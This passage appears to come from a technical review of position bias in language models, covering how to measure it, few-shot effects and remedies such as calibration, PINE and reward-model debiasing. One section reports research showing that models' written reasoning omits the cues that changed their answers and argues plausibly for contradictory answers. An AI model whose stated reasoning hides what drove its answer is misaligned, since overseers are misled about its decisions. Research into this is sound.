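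The next step is to make one option better by known amounts. For example, the tester can offer the same hotel twice at one price, then cut the price of one copy by 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. For written answers, the tester can add one, two or four errors to one of two identical copies. The model should see every pair in both orders.

The results are enough to calculate both terms of the equations, k·d and p. Suppose the model picks the better option 95% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. The log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), are 2.94 and 0.99. k·d is half their sum, about 2.0, and p is half their difference, about 1.0.

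The most useful result is how much better an option must be to win in both orders. If a model at temperature 0 keeps choosing the first hotel until the second is 10% cheaper, the first slot has the same effect as a 10% discount. If position settles only close calls, this threshold should be too small for a user to care about. A much larger threshold means that position overrides real preferences. Estimating p at several sizes of difference and levels of quality helps test for a fixed rule, which would give the same p throughout. Comparing temperatures 0 and 1, as Yin and colleagues did, can also reveal preferences that position hides.

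When quality can't be adjusted, the model's confidence is a rough substitute. In *Maya a1*, 54% of answers flipped in the third of questions where the model was least confident, and 8% in the third where it was most confident. Part of this link may be automatic, because an answer that flips was probably close to a tie in at least one order, which lowers its average confidence.

### Cross the examples with the questions

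A test of examples starts from the model's own habits. Use the earlier steps, without examples, to find the slot the model favours most and the one it favours least. Then prepare four versions of the prompt:

1. no examples
2. examples whose right answers are spread evenly over the slots
3. examples whose right answers are always in the favoured slot
4. examples whose right answers are always in the disfavoured slot

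Versions 2 to 4 should use the same example questions and differ only in the order of the options. With four options per question, four or eight examples allow the right answers to be spread evenly across the slots. Models may copy the answer of the last example, so in version 2 the right answer to that example should rotate through all the slots.

Put the same test questions through all four versions, rotating the options so that the right answer appears in every slot. For each version, take the logarithm of the favoured slot's probability divided by the disfavoured slot's, and average it over the rotations. The content of the options then cancels out under the simple equations, because each option has stood in both slots. If p is this average, two contrasts measure the effects:

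Amplifying = p(evenly spread) − p(no examples)

Teaching = [p(always favoured) − p(always disfavoured)] / 2

If p is 1 without examples and adding any examples doubles it, the amplifying contrast is 1 and the teaching contrast is 0. If examples instead move p by 2 towards the slot in their pattern, the amplifying contrast is 0 and the teaching contrast is 2.

For models that don't reveal probabilities, testers can replace p with accuracy when the right answer is in the favoured slot minus accuracy when it is in the disfavoured slot. This measure is less reliable because it can also shrink when examples make the task clearer and raise k. Including a few questions with identical options in each version helps separate changes in p from changes in k, because k has no effect when the options are the same.

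To test whether a model follows a pattern in which the right answers to the few-shot examples favor one position, testers can compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions after examples whose right answers are spread evenly across positions. They need to make this comparison separately for questions whose right answer is in the favored position, to measure how much the pattern helps, and for the remaining questions, to measure how much it harms.

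A positive teaching contrast does not always indicate a fault, since following a pattern can be sound inference. The clearest errors are wrong answers to questions the model reliably gets right without examples.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used a similar design, mainly with models that take images as well as text. They gave the models no examples, unbiased examples, or examples in which a cue always pointed to the right answer. The cues included hints, marks beside an option and the order of the options. They then measured the difference in accuracy between test questions where the cue pointed to the right answer and those where it pointed away from it.

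Biased examples increased this difference in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, but not significantly in the other models. Many differences were already large without examples. These results combine position with the other cues, so they don't show how examples affect position bias alone. The experiment also had no examples pointing to a position the model disfavours, so it couldn't show whether a pattern in the examples can reverse a model's existing preference.

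### What can mislead

In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers. Its 84% accuracy on 50 multiple-choice questions looked unremarkable, but it had chosen D 22 times and A and B only 8 times each. D was always last, so testing only one order could not distinguish a preference for the letter from a preference for the slot. The total-variation distance from an even split was 0.19, but small samples exaggerate this measure, and 50 unbiased choices among four slots would average about 0.10.

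Any average over both orders needs a flip rate beside it, because items decided by position pull the average towards 50%. When Żatuchin left out such items, the share of choices that went to model-written text changed by 14.5 percentage points on average and by 42.4 at most.

In Ovcharov's tests with the question visible, Llama 3.1 8B gave no readable answer letter in 47.5% of its replies. With the question hidden, DeepSeek-R1's parsing failures fell from 18.0% to 1.5% when it was allowed longer replies. Most of Pixtral Large's apparent failures were service errors that the test program had recorded as empty answers.

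Such gaps can change a result. In three runs of the same film comparison in Żatuchin's data, GPT-3.5 gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers, and it chose the model-written text in 54%, 66% and 70% of its valid answers. It helps to keep the raw replies, count invalid answers separately for each order, and calculate the results both with invalid answers left out and with them counted as wrong.

Placing the right answers at random in the few-shot examples can still create a pattern by accident. With five examples and four answer slots, there is a 41% chance that at least three right answers land in the same slot. Anyone publishing such a test should print the examples' answer key, which Li and colleagues did not do.

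**Reasoning that discusses only the content doesn't prove that position had no effect.** Balasubramanian and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check whether models' written reasoning acknowledged the cues that had changed their answers. When the right answer in every example was the first option, the models rarely mentioned this pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found a similar problem without planted cues. Asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered "Yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one commercial model but was 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on.

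## What attempts to remove the effect show

A remedy for position bias also tests an explanation of what causes it. For example, subtracting a fixed preference for slot A should stop a model's answers from changing with option order only if the preference is in fact fixed.

### Averaging over orders

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question in several orders and combine the results. In the two-option equations, averaging the model's log-odds across both orders cancels the pull p, provided that p is the same size whichever option it favors. If researchers combine only the final answers, a model whose pull is stronger than its preference chooses each option once, which produces a tie.

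With ratings, averaging can produce an answer that the model never gave. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rate sentences on a scale in both directions, then averaged the two ratings and rounded the result. If the model answers 5 both times, its two ratings are opposite extremes, but their average is "neutral". Averaging over label orders lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and averaging over example orders by 0.4. The researchers could not report a flip rate for either method, because averaging leaves only one answer per sentence.

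Averaging over option orders can't help much if the model has no correct preference to recover. *Maya a1* tested this with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that scores all the options at once and writes no text. A vote over several orders, weighted by the model's confidence, raised accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% and took about four times as much computing. Voting can't change an answer that is the same in every order, so the whole gain came from the 245 of 951 questions on which Laya's answer changed with the order. Accuracy on those questions rose only from about 42% to 44%. If position had mostly been overriding correct preferences, the vote should have recovered more of them. Order seems to have mattered mainly on questions that Laya couldn't answer in any case, many of them in languages it handles poorly.

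### Subtracting a fixed preference

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues developed for GPT-3, estimates a model's preference from a prompt with no real content:

1. Keep the instructions and examples, but replace the test sentence with "N/A".
2. Record the probability the model gives each label.
3. Divide the label probabilities for each real sentence by these values, and choose the label with the highest result.

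Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.68 when the input is "N/A" and 0.60 when it is a real review. The corrected scores for the review are 0.60/0.68 = 0.88 for "positive" and 0.40/0.32 = 1.25 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". In the equations, the correction lowers p by the same amount for every review.

With four examples in the prompt, this method raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. It also reduced the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. Many of the model's errors must therefore have come from a preference that was much the same for every story.

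But "N/A" can carry content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model leans towards "yes", apparently because the two texts match. Calibration then subtracts this judgment about content along with any bias. Using random words instead of "N/A" also failed on this task.

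PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses real questions instead. For a few questions, it moves the options through the slots and averages the probability the model gives each letter. Because each letter is paired with different options, the effects of their content should roughly cancel, leaving the model's preference for the letters. PriDe then removes this preference from the model's probabilities on the remaining questions.

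Dividing each option's probability by the average for its slot can stop a flip. In the two-option equations with k·d = 0.5 and p = 1, the model gives option a 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. Option b therefore gets 0.62 when it comes first, so the first slot averages 0.72 over the two orders and the second averages 0.28. When a comes second, its corrected score is 0.38/0.28 = 1.36, against 0.62/0.72 = 0.86 for b, so the model now chooses a in both orders.

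Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried both corrections on Qwen3-8B, along with a method that changes the task. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Method | Label-order flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Contextual calibration | +3.3 | −2.9 |
| Choosing the closest example | −18.1 | −0.7 |

Neither correction reduced the flips. The small increases are within the variation between datasets, so they are not good evidence of harm either.

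The corrections would fail in this way if the flips came from a tendency to give good things high numbers. The pull towards 5 on good reviews and the pull towards 1 on bad reviews would cancel when averaged, leaving almost nothing for PriDe to subtract.

This was also a hard test for PriDe, because the researchers estimated the preference from only ten sentences and two label orders. Reversing a five-point scale swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 but leaves 3 in place, so PriDe couldn't separate a preference for the number 3 from a tendency to find sentences neutral. Using every rotation of the labels would have avoided this.

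The method that worked, listwise-compare, shows the model one labelled example for each rating and asks which is closest in sentiment to the new sentence. It does this with five sets of examples and takes the most common answer, separately for each direction of the scale. The rating number now mostly identifies an example, so its usual meaning should matter less. The method's success fits the explanation above, but the vote over five sets may also have made the answers more consistent.

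Combining many comparisons does not by itself produce the improvement. When Qwen3-8B compared each sentence with the examples one at a time, label-order flips rose by 27.8 points, although this method combined even more answers. The results for both comparison methods are averages over three datasets, while those for the two corrections cover five, so the sizes of the changes are not exactly comparable.

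### Taking order out of attention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested the architectural explanation by changing how the network processes a list. Their method, PINE, needs no training and makes two changes to the attention step in every layer:

- **Attention between options runs both ways.** PINE lifts the causal mask between options, so each can draw on the other, while words within an option still attend only to earlier words.
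- **Relevance replaces the order in the prompt.** PINE measures how strongly each option attends to the others before position encoding has any effect. It then gives the most relevant options the nearest positions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the output then can't depend on the order of the options. Since the flip rate is zero by design, the experiment can only test whether the decisions improve. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. The midpoint is the average of the first two columns.

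| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Midpoint | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 43.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
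| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 points over shuffled pairs "in most cases". Four of the nine gains fall in that range, and the others run from 0.8 to 11.7 points. On the full benchmark, which also covers chat and safety, the gains were smaller (0.6 to 5.1 points), and Qwen 1.5 72B lost 1.1 points.

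Shuffling puts the better response first about half the time, so accuracy should be close to the midpoint between the scores for the two fixed orders, but it is almost 8 points lower for Llama 3 8B and about 9 points lower for Qwen 1.5 32B. PINE scored less than a point above the midpoint for these two models. It beat the midpoint in eight of the nine models, by almost 10 points in one case, so it usually did more than average out the two orders.

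Removing the order effect doesn't always improve decisions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that stops the responses from attending to each other and gives them the same positions. It is equally insensitive to order, but Llama 3 8B scored only 56.5% with it. The model may need to take one response into account while reading the other to judge them well.

PINE confirms that order affects the answer through the causal mask and the position encoding. These are the only places where order enters a transformer's computation, so even the effect of a habit learned in training must depend on them. PINE's success therefore can't explain why Qwen 1.5 4B did better when the right response came second, while the 110B version did better when it came first. The proof also doesn't rule out label bias, because a letter attached to a response is part of its text.

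Training can make a model less sensitive to position without changing either component. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, had models answer questions from 20 documents. They recorded each model's output when the document with the answer was in a favourable position, then trained the model to produce the same output when the document was elsewhere. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B's accuracy ranged from 60.7% to 72.5% across document positions before training, and from 70.5% to 73.3% after. The architecture evidently doesn't force a gap as large as the original one, at least when the task is finding information rather than choosing between options.

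### Shuffled training or a different layout

*Maya a1* compares training and architecture in the same model. The researchers trained Laya on 2,818 questions in three ways. The first kept the options in their original order, and the second shuffled them each time the model saw a question. The third combined shuffling with a parallel layout, in which every option starts at the same position number and the main part of the network processes each option without attending to the others.

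The last two columns of the table come from lists of identical options. They show the ratio of the most likely slot's probability to the least likely slot's, which would be 1 for a model with no preference.

| Version | Flip rate | Accuracy | Ratio, 3 options | Ratio, 12 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 25.8% | 69.1% | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Trained in original order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
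| Trained with shuffling | 7.2% | 86.3% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Trained with shuffling and parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Training with shuffled options removed most of the flips, but shuffling accounts for only a small part of the reduction. Training with the options in their original order lowered the flip rate by 14.4 points, and shuffling them lowered it by another 4.2. The 4.2-point difference is uncertain because the flip rates overlapped across random seeds, ranging from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it.

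The shuffled model flipped less often on realistic questions, but it still preferred some slots when the options were identical. In lists of 12, this preference was weaker than the released model's but stronger than that of the model trained in the original order. In lists of three, it was slightly stronger than both. Training seems to have raised k in the equations, so content outweighed p more often. Only the parallel layout made preferences nearly equal across slots.

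The parallel layout resembles the method that lowered Llama 3 8B's score, but it barely reduced Laya's accuracy. Laya had the advantage of being trained with the layout. Its last two layers also let the options exchange information without using their positions, so it could still compare them.

A preference for certain option names persisted under the new layout, further evidence that slot and label biases have separate causes. It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary language models. On three question sets given to both models, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items, while the released Laya changed its answer on up to 31.7%.

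### Training a model to ignore a cue

A 2024 experiment by Chua and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to ignore a visible cue without becoming less sensitive to order. They recorded GPT-3.5's reasoning on ordinary questions, added a user's suggested answer to the questions, and trained the model to give its original reasoning anyway. They trained a control version on the same kind of reasoning without the added suggestions.

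This consistency training also reduced the effect of some cues it had not included. In one test, a black square marked the right answer in each few-shot example and a wrong answer in the new question. Initially, the square made GPT-3.5 choose the marked answer 52 percentage points more often than it otherwise would. The effect fell to 21 points after consistency training and to 34 points in the control version.

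Order effects hardly changed after training. When GPT-3.5 judged which of two responses was better, swapping their order changed its verdict in 51% of cases before training and 49% afterwards. The control version's rate was 48%.

Chua and colleagues suggest that reordering is harder to resist because there is no biasing text for the model to ignore. A user's suggestion and a black square are both added to the prompt, but a list always has some order. However, the training contained no pairs of reordered prompts, so it didn't test whether a model can learn to ignore order. The order measure also counted random changes, and there was no particular reason to expect this training to reduce those.

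A remedy that weakened GPT-3.5's tendency to follow a pattern of marks in the examples barely changed its sensitivity to option order. The two tendencies probably depend on different mechanisms, at least in that model. This is relevant to the claim that examples strengthen positional shortcuts.

### Position bias in reward models

Language models could learn to prefer an answer slot from the reward models used to train them. A reward model scores responses, and training makes a language model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to each multiple-choice question in slots A to D in turn and measured each reward model's accuracy for each slot. They found position bias in all five reward models they tested.

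To remove the bias, researchers looked for directions in the model's internal vectors that represented the chosen position. For each of the four slots, they took the average vector for responses that chose that slot and subtracted the average for the other responses. They scaled the difference to a vector u of length one and replaced each new vector h with h − (h·u)u, which removes the component of h along u.

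The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the slots on school mathematics questions, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 4.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 16.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 7.7 |

The correction removed most of the bias in DeBERTa, an older and much weaker model. It reduced the bias modestly in AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B and made no significant difference in the other two models. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

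Bias remained in the newer models after the correction, so position must also affect their scores in some way other than a fixed preference along these four directions, perhaps one that depends on the content of the answer. Each slot had its own letter, so the directions combine slot with label. But labels can't be the whole cause. When Fein and colleagues listed the options in a sentence without letters, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on the mathematics questions still differed by 24.3 points between first and last place. The correction reduced the difference to 19.1 points.

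A reward model that scores the first option too highly would teach a language model to choose it, and that bias could remain after training. The four newer reward models favoured the first option over the last. Fein and colleagues warn that training could pass on such biases, but they didn't train a language model to test this. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same language model, one with the original reward model and one with a corrected version, then compare how strongly each favours one position when the options are identical.
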